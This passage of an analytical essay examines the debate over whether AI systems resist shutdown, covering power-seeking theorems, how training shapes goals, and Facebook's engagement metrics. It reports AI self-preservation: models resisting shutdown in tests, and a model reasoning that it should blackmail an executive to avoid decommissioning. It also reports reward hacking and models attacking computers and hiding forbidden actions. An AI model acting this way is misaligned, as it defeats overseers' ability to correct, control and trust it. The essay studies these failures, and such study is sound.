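Zador doubted that disabling anyone was the robot's best plan. He argued that attacking people is risky unless the robot is omnipotent, because they may retaliate. Russell replied that he was talking about the MDP as he had defined it, and that Zador was in effect denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Zador thought it was more like answering 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4, which is correct but not a natural or likely answer.

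Zador and Russell were each right about a different problem. Zador's objection is reassuring about weak machines, but less so about the powerful ones that Russell had in mind. Suppose that disabling the switch gives other people a 10% chance of stopping the robot before it delivers the coffee. The robot then has a 90% chance of delivering the coffee if it disables the switch and a 95% chance if it doesn't. It leaves the switch alone, but only because disabling it would probably lose more than it gained. If a more capable robot could cut the risk of being stopped to 2%, it would have a 98% chance of delivering the coffee after disabling the switch, so it would disable it.

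Alexander Turner, who was trying to prove theorems about instrumental convergence when the debate began, later criticised both sides in his *review of debate on instrumental convergence*. He thought the exchange was "really, really confused", although he often agreed with Russell and Bengio. He argued that they should have specified a task environment (the states, the actions and what each action does) and the objectives they thought the machine might have. They could then have debated how probable it was that seeking power would be the best policy. Without that, Russell could describe a world in which resisting shutdown served the machine's objective, and Zador could describe one in which it didn't, but neither example showed what to expect from real machines. Turner also thought Zador and LeCun's essay had raised a good question, which was why people, who choose the objective, must choose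 one that rewards seeking power.

Turner has since added a warning to his review. He now thinks it is a mistake to treat a reward function as a description of a trained system's goals, because rewards during training change how the system works internally without necessarily giving it the goal of getting reward. So even if resistance is the best policy for a given reward, a machine trained on that reward may not learn to resist.

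### How many objectives favour resistance?

Turner and his colleagues eventually proved a theorem about the first of these. In a simplified case, a machine can shut down or go on to one of nine other final states, and someone assigns the ten rewards at random. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is the best choice for only one reward function in ten. Objectives that favour shutdown become rarer as it closes off more options. Clark (2026) points out in *The Veto Variable* that the theorem concerns most reward functions in environments with certain symmetries, not every reward function.

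The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that because designers don't pick objectives at random, power-seeking theorems show at most that designers need to exercise some judgment. He accepts that choosing a good reward function may be difficult, but says that this needs a separate argument. A commenter on *Fetch The Coffee!* had already suggested why the theorems might matter anyway. If you had a proof that typing random characters into your computer would probably make it explode, it would be wiser to find out what sets off the explosion than to carry on working because you never type at random. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how often careful designers will fail.

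The results also depend on how one models a random objective. Clark reports that another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, found that an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to preserve those desires and keep its options open. But Gallow gave at most a 50% chance that it would act to promote its own survival.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár tried in 2023 to bring the mathematics closer to how developers train machines. Thorstad describes their model in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). During training, a machine visits only some states and learns a reward function. This function must lead to the best behaviour in the states the machine visited, but it can take any value elsewhere. Krakovna and Kramár assume that the machine is equally likely to learn any reward function that meets this condition. They then put the machine in a new situation, where it can shut down or move to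 other states it has never visited. At least one of these is a recurrent state, meaning that some policy is guaranteed to bring the machine back to it.

Suppose the learned reward function gives 1 point per step for being shut down and 0.2 per step for a recurrent state in which the machine can simply stay. The machine earns the most by shutting down. If the two numbers are swapped, it earns the most by going to the recurrent state, as long as it doesn't discount the future too heavily. Training never covered either state, so both reward functions are equally consistent with it. Krakovna and Kramár prove that a swap like this turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that doesn't. Adding more recurrent states makes more swaps possible, and the probability that the machine will accept shutdown can become arbitrarily low.

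Thorstad objects to Krakovna and Kramár's assumption that all the remaining reward functions are equally likely. Suppose you came across somebody's pet albino snake, unattended. You have probably never been in this situation, but you would leave the snake alone because you know what theft is. On their assumption, a machine that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be no more likely to leave the albino snake than to take it. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems learn general features of situations, such as what stealing is, and apply them to new cases, though not perfectly. A machine could learn in the same way that it should honour shutdown requests.

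This criticism of the theorem is convincing, and Krakovna and Kramár did not claim that such situations are common or would lead to catastrophe. But good generalisation doesn't always favour shutdown. A machine will extend whatever its training taught it, so an agent trained mainly to finish tasks despite obstacles might treat a shutdown as another obstacle. Thorstad accepts the related suggestion that developers should give machines ample experience of shutdown requests during training, and denies only that the theorem supports it.

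### Machines with more than one goal

The theorems are attempts to make a more familiar argument rigorous. In Bostrom's standard statement of it, certain things, such as survival, would help with a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful, let alone sacrifice everything else for it. Yet the argument for existential catastrophe depends on machines pursuing power so far that humanity permanently loses control.

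Thorstad makes the same criticism of the argument about shutdown. Survival may serve one of a machine's goals without serving the whole set, which may also include respect for what people want. Anyone who predicts resistance has to say which goals are in the set, how much weight each has and how the machine trades them off. They also have to show that the machine would resist even when carrying on would cause a catastrophe, although a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals it might have, such as delivering goods to customers.

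The coffee robot has only one goal. Suppose it also values leaving its owner in control, and this second goal is worth *w* on the same scale as the coffee. It leaves the switch alone if *w* is more than 0.05. If *w* is only 0.01, it still disables the switch, even though it cares about its owner's control. The threshold is the same as for LeCun's penalty, because a goal of leaving the switch alone is mathematically equivalent to a penalty for disabling it. LeCun expected engineers to write this term, while Thorstad thinks a machine could acquire it in training, as part of an understanding of morality broad enough to cover the kitchen door as well.

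Thorstad offers some evidence that machines have this understanding. Russell imagined a superintelligent system, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, that gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, already far from the best model available, whether it would do this in the machine's place. It refused, because its aim would be to save lives and not to cause unnecessary harm. This counts against the idea that a capable machine must take every instruction literally. It is much weaker evidence about what such a machine would do when resisting shutdown helped it, since a machine can give the right moral answer without giving it enough weight when it acts.

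Thorstad has shown that the argument for resistance is incomplete, but not that machines will have the right goals with the right weights. He also holds the argument to a high standard, because his target is the argument for existential catastrophe. Russell's claim that a machine will resist correction could be true and very important even if the resistance never led to such a catastrophe. For example, most banks would worry about a trading program that kept itself running through an afternoon of disastrous trades.

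Clark argues that even a machine that correctly values human welfare could have a reason to weaken people's control over it. Destroying humanity would defeat its goal, but the people who can stop it may be a tiny fraction of those whose welfare it counts. Suppose it adds up the welfare of a million people, all equally well off, and ten of them hold the off switch. Even if bypassing those ten left them with no welfare, the total would fall by only one part in 100,000. A slightly larger combined gain for everyone else would outweigh that loss. The machine might not have to harm the ten at all, since it could make itself indispensable instead.

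This result depends on adding welfare up in that way, and on the harm being confined to the overseers. It also requires a machine that treats its objective as settled and sees no value in being corrected about the objective or about its mistakes in pursuing it. Clark admits that people disagree about how many machines are like this. Replying to Gallow, Clark also concedes that the argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, and so cannot be used to predict what a machine will do. It is reasonable to conclude that a machine with a settled objective usually has some reason to avoid shutdown, and that whether it acts on that reason depends on everything else it values and on what it would lose by resisting.

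### When someone asks it to stop

Now suppose the robot's owner tells it to stop, which raises the chance of a shutdown from 5% to 90%. Disabling the switch now gains 0.90 instead of 0.05. If the coffee is all that counts, the request only gives the robot a stronger reason to resist.

Thorstad thinks that asking a machine to shut down would usually make it less inclined to resist. He is responding to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who proved that, under certain conditions, an agent will prevent a shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on, and will cause one if it prefers what it expects when it is off. One condition is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the consequences. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. A request can change an agent's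 choice because it is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and because an agent that cares about people's wishes will prefer to comply.

Neither helps much with the coffee robot. If its owner shouts that the kitchen is on fire, the robot learns something relevant to delivering coffee, but if the owner shouts that the robot is about to step on the baby, it learns nothing that affects its score. Thorstad's example of a machine that responds properly to requests is one that plays an assistance game, which is Russell's own remedy. Thorstad's argument is a strong objection to the claim that all capable machines will resist shutdown, but it does little to defend machines that treat a fixed objective as the whole truth.

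### Tests on language models

Some language models have already resisted shutdown in tests. In the most comprehensive study that Thorstad found, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen leading models on a harmless task. The three most capable models resisted in most runs, but Thorstad thinks most of the results for the other ten could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Telling the models to allow the shutdown almost eliminated resistance in two of the three most capable models and reduced it in the third. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that even clearer instructions eliminated it completely in the three models they tested.

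Thorstad accepts that future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless developers prevent it, but he doesn't think the tests show that they would resist when the result would be catastrophic. Nothing important was at stake in the tests, they came from a single study of a single task, and much of the stubborn resistance came from one model. The low stakes matter most, because a machine that carries on with a trivial task may have misunderstood which instruction took priority.

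The effect of clearer instructions is also hard to reconcile with a coffee robot whose objective stays the same whatever anyone says to it. These models seem to have treated the request to allow a shutdown as part of their task, which is closer to Thorstad's picture of an agent with several goals. But the most capable models still resisted by default, and this changed because researchers knew what to look for and wrote an instruction to prevent it. LeCun's safeguard terms similarly depend on someone having thought of the problem first.

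## Do deployed AI systems pursue a fixed objective at all?

Late in the Facebook thread *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun questioned whether any real system consults its objective before every move, as the coffee robot does. He objected that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Developers train a system in advance to optimise an objective, he wrote, and it then does its task "with no regards to the objective". He concluded that it has no way to depart spontaneously from its original behaviour.

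### Training first, running afterwards

A program that labels photographs shows what LeCun meant. During training, an algorithm compares the program's labels with the correct ones and adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the program uses them to calculate a label for each photo. Nothing in that calculation works to reduce the loss or gives the program a reason to resist deletion.

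*Two notions of a goal* makes the same distinction between learning from feedback and acting on what was learned. If an agent's training has a cut-off, the agent still acts after release but no longer learns from feedback. People, by contrast, learn and act at the same time.

Russell also used photo labelling as an example, because in 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled people as gorillas. An objective that only counts errors can lead to such labels. Suppose the software estimates a 60% chance that a photo shows a gorilla and a 40% chance that it shows a person. If every mistake carries a penalty of 1, the label "gorilla" has an expected penalty of 0.4 and "person" has an expected penalty of 0.6, so the software chooses "gorilla". If calling a person a gorilla carries a penalty of 100, the expected penalty of that label rises to 40, and the software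 should use it only when it is about 99% sure. Better training photos would have made the software uncertain less often, but the objective would still have determined which label it chose when it was uncertain.

So a wrong objective can do harm even when the machine itself pursues no objective. Russell is criticizing the design process here, in which somebody chose a penalty for errors and treated it as complete. His shutdown argument, however, applies only to a machine that works toward something while it is running. LeCun's objection answers that argument well for the photo labeller and for most AI in use in 2019.

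Saying that deployed systems don't pursue a fixed objective is a poor answer to Russell when applied to the machines LeCun wants to build. LeCun said in the thread that nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine that could invent new strategies for its objective in the real world. In 2022 he published a design that attempts this, and the machine it describes would plan to minimize a built-in cost while running. Some simpler systems also keep learning after release. Russell advised against using reinforcement learning with a fixed objective in systems that deal with people, because such a system keeps learning how to manipulate them.

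### Many narrow services

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, extended the objection beyond single systems. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a job such as translating a book, proving a theorem or designing a machine part. Some services would develop new ones. Together, the services could do whatever people might want from a superintelligent machine, without any one system having plans for the world.

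Drexler starts from the same theory of rational choice as Russell. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require an agent's choices to be consistent, but an agent that does nothing or acts only once meets them. Rationality therefore doesn't imply far-reaching goals. Drexler also uses the orthogonality thesis against the argument for instrumental goals. If almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, a superintelligent system can have the goal of translating one sentence. Google's translation software had no goal beyond that, and a more intelligent version need not have one either. Guarding an off switch would be wasted effort in a task that ends within a second, and developers who want fast, cheap software can train the system not to do it.

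He also denies that a set of services must act like one large agent. One service can propose a plan while another looks for faults in it, and a customer who distrusts an answer can ask a competing service.

The economist Robin Hanson used Drexler's model against Russell in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a 2020 review of the book. Russell asked AI researchers to give up fixed objectives, even ones like the travel time that a GPS minimises. Hanson thought this a huge and expensive demand, and said Russell had "not made a remotely sufficient case" for it. If AI turned out to be many small services, he argued, none would have a very global scope of action. He compared Russell's warning to one made in 1500 about nuclear weapons, and preferred to wait until people had concrete systems to make safe.

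Those systems have since arrived, and they are less narrow than Drexler expected. He found it implausible that developers would do best by training a single system for jobs as different as conversation, driving and AI research. General-purpose language models now hold conversations and do a good deal of AI research. According to a list of Anthropic's actions by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, its language model Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a blog post from October 2026, reproduces the list.

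In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler thought the model in his earlier report still fitted well, although the technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. He has a point, since each call to a language model takes in text, returns text and ends. But developers now put these calls in a loop, connect the model to other software and tell it to carry on until the job is done. The service then has whatever goal the customer gives it, which may be open-ended. Drexler himself had imagined that a system with free access to the internet, which learned by reinforcement to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts, might bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid.

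Drexler offered the services model partly as advice. The advice is good, but Russell's worry would remain even if everyone followed it, because a narrow service can still have wide effects. Russell wrote that Facebook's platform was "not super-smart but it is super-powerful", since it reached billions of people for hours every day.

### What reward teaches a machine

Alexander Turner, whose power-seeking theorems came up earlier, made a more radical objection in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that even when training produces a machine with goals, the reward used in training need not be one of them. He was mainly discussing policy-gradient methods, the kind of reinforcement learning most common for language models. These methods let the system act, then adjust its weights to make actions that led to a high reward more likely in similar situations. The system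 doesn't have to know about the reward or want it for this to work.

For example, suppose a robot earns one point for reaching its charger, and the charger is the only red object in every training room. A robot gets full marks whether its goal is to reach the charger, to reach red things, or to earn points, so the reward doesn't favor any of these goals over the others. If someone later leaves a red bucket in the room, the first robot still goes to the charger, while the second may go to the bucket. The third might look for a way to edit its score.

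Turner's best-known comparison is between reinforcement learning and evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an animal's genes, but it produced people who care about food, friends and children, and who rarely think about gene frequencies. Similarly, we can't infer that a machine wants reward just because we selected it for reward, though reinforcement learning might still produce one that does.

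Textbooks contain proofs that reinforcement learning will find the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that these proofs assume a learner that explores everything. No real learner does, and a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. If the proofs applied to people, anyone's brain could force them to become a drug addict, however far away the drugs were, but a person who never tries cocaine never learns to crave it. Similarly, Russell's vacuum cleaner would earn the most reward by tipping out dust and cleaning it up again, but a robot that learns by trial and error will find this policy only if it happens to tip out some dust in training and earns points for cleaning it up.

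Turner's essay allows exceptions. A machine that searches for the plan with the highest reward does have reward as its target, and LeCun's 2022 design comes close to this. The essay also deferred discussion of language models, which are trained on a lot of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since acknowledged that they may therefore already have some tendency to produce reasoning about it, which reinforcement learning could strengthen.

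### How a language model comes to have goals

*God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blog post from September 2026, describes language models as "grown, not built". Developers write the training procedure, but nobody writes down the finished model's goals. The procedure usually has three main stages, each with its own objective.

In training to predict text, a language model reads part of a passage and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually comes next. If that probability was 25%, the loss is 1.39, and if it was 50%, 0.69. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over a very large amount of text. People wrote most of this text beforehand, so the model cannot improve its score by changing the world.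 It learns to continue a saint's diary or a blackmailer's letter in keeping with the aims each expresses.

**Human feedback.** Developers next train the model on sample conversations, and then on people's judgments of its answers. They typically train a second network, called a preference model, to predict which answers people would rate highly, and then adjust the language model to score well on it. The objective is now predicted approval, which can be a poor proxy for good behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's preference models was bad at assessing how an AI agent should behave in an ethical dilemma. The preference model had learned from conversations, but agents also take actions such as sending emails and running programs.

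**Reinforcement on tasks.** Since 2025, AI companies have relied much more on a third stage, in which the model works through a long problem, often in programming or mathematics, and earns a reward if its final result passes an automatic test. This strengthens whatever behavior led to a passing result, including persistence and finding ways around obstacles. It also strengthens shortcuts that the test fails to catch, such as writing a program that just prints the expected answers. A model that does this has exploited the objective, though it doesn't necessarily care about reward for its own sake.

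LeCun was right that the training algorithm does the optimising in all three stages and stops when training stops. But the finished model has learned to pursue goals, and a user can give it a new one by typing it in. An agent can repair a website one day and book flights the next without any change to its weights.

Anthropic's blackmail test shows how much such a system can improvise. In the fictional scenario, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and is about to decommission the model. Its instructions give it the goal of serving American interests. Kutasov and colleagues quote a model reasoning that decommissioning "would end my ability to do so", and that it must therefore use the affair to stop him. Russell's coffee robot reasons the same way, but here the goal came from the instructions, and training had not rewarded the model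 for blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude misbehaved mainly because of a gap in its safety training. They think it treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned from science fiction about how AIs behave in such stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not named Claude. Its behaviour seems to have depended on which character it took itself to be, and a fixed objective would not produce that pattern.

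Some sceptics would say that none of this amounts to wanting anything. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a computer scientist's blog post about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences. An exchange in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* offers a good answer. One participant grants that language models seem to have no preferences about their training objective, and none that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or the surrounding software supplies them. Someone objects that one can plan the destruction of the world without wanting to destroy it. The reply is that this shows only that one can plan without wanting that particular thing, not that one can plan without wanting anything. An agent that works for ten hours on a program, and changes its approach whenever something fails, behaves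 as though it wants the program to work. That is enough for Russell's argument, since he treats utility as a description of behaviour.

### How far alignment training carries over

If training doesn't simply install its objective in a machine, experiments are needed to find out what the machine learns. Kutasov and colleagues ran several, mostly on older Claude models. In three kinds of fictional scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time on average.

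The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples, very similar to the test, in which an AI resisted temptation. This reduced the rate at which the model gave in only to 15%. Training on a new set of examples, in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values, reduced it to about 3%. A scoring rule based only on the AI's choice would have rated both sets equally, but the models learned different things from them, as one would expect from Turner's argument.

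The most efficient training material, which looked nothing like the test, consisted of conversations in which the AI gave thoughtful advice to a person facing an ethical dilemma. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like examples, which had brought the rate down to about 1%, and produced better behaviour on a broader set of checks. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

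In another experiment, a model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after it was trained on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Few if any of the stories were about blackmail. In further tests, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results support Thorstad's view that a model can learn general features of right and wrong and apply them in new situations. They also show that a good score can be misleading. Anthropic's summary of the work, quoted on a page also titled *Teaching Claude why*, says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, where Opus 4 had sometimes blackmailed people in 96% of runs. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero by training on scenarios like the test. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than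 Opus 4.5, whose training used the newer methods. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained other models to do better on benchmarks for ten kinds of misbehaviour and succeeded with all ten, but here too, better scores may be weak evidence of better conduct elsewhere.

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training tasks reward cheating. They also found that even Opus 4.5 gave somewhat different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", so the model had not fully taken on the character they were teaching it.

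Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, gave a gloomier assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also noted that Claude and other systems had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The advice experiment shows that careful training can generalise widely, but developers can't yet rely on it to do so.

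### When the machine learns a different goal

Russell's first claim still holds as a description of how developers work, but not of what the finished machine is trying to do. He told Rossi to "check the textbook", and nearly all the methods in it do need someone to supply an objective before they can start. Developers of language models also specify an objective for each stage of training, even if they revise it for the next model.

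That leaves Russell's diagnosis incomplete, but it is not much comfort, because it gives developers a second way to fail. They can choose the wrong objective and get exactly what they asked for, as King Midas did, or they can choose the right one and get a machine that learned something else. A machine trained to value gold, for example, may learn to value anything yellow, and its developers may not find out until it encounters something yellow that isn't gold.

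Researchers at CHAI, Russell's centre in Berkeley, have discussed this second failure. Their *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023) summarises another essay by Turner, which describes a common plan for making AI safe, in which developers express what they want in a loss function, train the AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that loss. Turner argues that each step involves either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. He would rather ask directly which kinds of training produce good values, and Kutasov and colleagues' experiments begin to address that question.

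Developers can't reliably look inside a model and read off its goals. Research teams trying to map which combinations of artificial neurons stand for which concepts have produced different maps of the same model. Lindsey adds that reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. After Claude hacked strangers' computers, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the cause was a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retracted the letter, according to Calvin's list. To rule out misaligned goals, developers would need a way to find out what the model's goals are.

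Russell's proposal runs into the same difficulty. A programmer can write uncertainty about human preferences into a small planning system, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did in their paperclips-and-staples example, but a developer who tries to train it into a large neural network might instead get a machine that has learned to ask permission in the situations where its trainers rewarded asking.

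## Does ordinary engineering already correct bad objectives?

The first objection many engineers would raise is that developers can usually look at what a machine does and try again, whether it went wrong because they chose a bad objective or because it learned something else. An objective may be fixed while a program is running, but it won't last long if the company watches its software, patches the objective when something goes wrong and replaces it when patches stop helping. On this view, Russell describes a single version of a program when he should judge the program together with the people who maintain it.

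### LeCun and Russell on Facebook's metrics

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019), LeCun argued that the important thing is to have a mechanism for changing objectives quickly when problems surface. His example was Facebook, where he worked. He wrote that the company had stopped maximising clickthroughs several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He said it had also limited the spread of clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends over those that came directly from publishers.

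Russell replied that this "makes my point for me". He said Facebook had dropped those objectives because they were wrong, but only after building them into a platform that reached billions of people. He thought it fortunate that the company had been able to reset the platform, but assumed that it was still optimising a fixed objective. He added that nobody could switch it off, because it belonged to a corporation designed to maximise profit.

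LeCun called the Facebook story "unremarkable". He wrote that contracts, regulations and laws are proxies for what a society wants, and that people have to revise them as loopholes and bad effects appear. He thought he and Russell might agree on some points, chiefly that objectives must be updatable and that people must update them whenever bad effects emerge.

Russell could accept all of this and keep his criticism, because he was asking whether developers put wrong objectives into powerful systems, while LeCun was asking whether they fix them afterwards. LeCun's list also mixes technical requirements with requirements about company behavior. An engineer can build a system whose objective is easy to update, but whether a company updates it when harm appears depends on what the company notices and what the change would cost.

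### What Facebook changed

Facebook's announcements broadly support LeCun's account, but they also show that the company had started using time spent as a signal partly to correct for the faults of clicks. In an early measure against clickbait, quoted by Nieman Lab, Facebook counted how long people spent reading an article after they clicked on it, because someone who came straight back had probably been disappointed. Yu and Tas (2015), in *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories*, announced that the News Feed would also consider how long people looked at a post. Users had told Facebook that they valued some posts, such as news of a serious event, that they didn't want to like or comment on. A person with a slow connection may spend ten seconds on a story without enjoying it, so the two engineers compared the time spent on each story with the time the same person spent on others. In *More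 Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing* (2016), Facebook added predicted reading time, with a threshold to avoid favouring long articles.

These were careful patches of the kind LeCun had in mind. Meanwhile, the company had a target for how much time people spent on its apps. Good Morning America (2026) reported on a 2016 email, shown at a trial in Los Angeles, in which Mark Zuckerberg aimed to increase that time by 12% over three years.

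According to Fortune (2018), Zuckerberg told product teams in January 2018 to stop focusing on helping people find relevant content and to help them have "more meaningful social interactions". He wrote that helping people connect was "more important than maximizing the time they spend on Facebook" (quoted in WGBH, 2018). Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, explained that the News Feed would favour posts likely to start conversations, especially among friends and family. Fortune (2018) reported that the changes cut time spent on Facebook by roughly 5%. LeCun's dates are therefore about right, and the company accepted a drop in usage.

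The new objective also went wrong. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, describes how Facebook measured meaningful interaction. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people involved knew each other. Without the multipliers, a holiday photo with 100 likes would score 100, while a post with ten likes and ten furious comments would score 310. Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage in their posts. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had caused its posts to go from half negative to 80% negative.

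In the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook's data scientists that their feeds had become worse. In April 2019, five months before LeCun cited Facebook as an example of successful correction, one data scientist proposed limiting the spread of posts passed along to people who didn't follow the original poster. The public didn't learn of these warnings until 2021. In the spring of 2020, Facebook reduced the algorithm's boost for posts likely to travel down long chains of shares, but mainly for civic and health information. Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change if it significantly reduced engagement. The company did not announce until August 2021 that it was expanding tests that put less weight on comments and shares for political posts.

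A Facebook spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. Nieman Lab reported data showing more divisive articles and angry reactions about 14 months after the change, though it acknowledged that such content might have increased even without the algorithm's influence. So these documents don't establish how much the objective harmed society. But they show that the company's own researchers thought the objective rewarded harmful posts, and that the company was slow to fix it partly because a fix would lower the metric it was trying to raise.

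Zuckerberg testified in February 2026 that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had deliberately moved from time-based goals to a focus on usefulness. But *Zuckerberg on the stand amid claims Meta failed to protect kids online* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) also quotes his "basic assumption" that people will use something more if it is valuable, which makes time spent a sign of success again. Meta (2025) told investors that its AI recommendations had led to 5% more time on Facebook in the third quarter of that year. Digital Trends' *Meta used AI to make your Instagram feed harder to quit* reports that time on Instagram later grew by double digits after further AI changes. These figures don't show that Meta trains its algorithms to maximise time spent, but a company that kept whichever changes raised it would be optimising it without ever writing it down as the objective.

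### How much time is there to fix a mistake?

Facebook had several years to correct its mistakes, but engineers might not have that long with a more powerful system. Suppose a system with a faulty objective does one unit of damage a day, and the damage becomes permanent at 100 units. Engineers then have 100 days to notice the problem and fix it. If a system with the same fault has 20 times the reach, it does 20 units a day, and they have only five days. A team that needs a week, which is ample time for the first system, would be too late to fix the second.

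Bengio raised this worry at the end of the Facebook thread. He expected smarter agents to find it easier to cheat, and if they do, their mistakes may also be harder to notice.

Trial and error works when people can see the harm, undo it, and fix its cause before the harm becomes permanent. Someone must also be able and willing to change the objective. A bad translation meets these conditions, because the reader can often see that it makes no sense and ask for another. A slow change in millions of people's political opinions is much harder to see, and the old opinions can't simply be restored. Facebook was always able to change its objective but not always willing. If machines resist revision, as Russell argues they may, people could also lose the ability to change the objective.

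The economist Robin Hanson argues from precedent. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, he writes that people have almost always waited until they had fairly concrete designs before working out how to make them safe, and he asks why they can't do so again. LeCun had made a similar point in the thread, noting that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. Russell compares advanced AI to an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, and says nobody would think it too soon to worry about that. Hanson replies that the warning about AI is much vaguer, because people are being told that some sort of "thing" will "interact" with them in some way. He says they will know a lot more a decade beforehand, and until then he would collect general resources and wait.

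Hanson is right that early work can be wasted on designs nobody builds. But his precedents are mostly failures that left people able to learn from them. When a jetliner lost a wing, engineers could examine the wreckage and change later designs. Waiting is a poor policy if the first serious failure might leave nobody to learn from it, and Hanson's argument depends on having that decade of warning. The argument is also much weaker than it was in 2020, because developers now have concrete systems with known failures to work on.

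### When revising the objective helps

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out mathematically when an incomplete objective does harm and when revising it helps. Both were at Russell's centre in Berkeley. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The person relies on a robot to change the world and can include only some of the attributes in its objective.

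Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and each of these gets a score. True utility is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. The designers give the system a proxy objective containing only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the service begins with low scores on those two and high scores on the others, and that no score can fall below zero.

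| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. True utility rises at first, because the service badly needed revenue and engagement, but then falls below where it started. Anyone who checked partway through would have concluded that the objective was good.

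In this version the loss is limited, because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed objective that leaves something out eventually makes the person worse off without limit. The conditions are roughly that a world pushed too far in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low.

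Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person review the results at regular intervals and either change the proxy or switch the robot off. At each review, the proxy should contain the attributes for which a little more of the shared resource would do the most good. At the start, these are revenue and engagement. If the system overshoots until those two are at 6 and the others are at about 3.7, the person should replace them with diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revisions like these keep improving true utility until the attributes the person cares about most are equally worth increasing.

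The proof requires that the robot change the world slowly compared with the time between reviews, never sacrifice an omitted attribute for nothing, and not interfere with the person's attempts to revise the proxy. Without the second condition, the robot might wreck the community's well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

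This result shows that a fixed objective can be disastrous and that updating it can prevent the disaster, so it partly supports both sides. But the person in the model knows how much each attribute matters and can add any of them to the proxy, including community well-being, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call extremely challenging to measure. Facebook ran into this problem in 2018, when it realized it had neglected people's relationships and tried to add them to its objective, but could only measure comments and shares.

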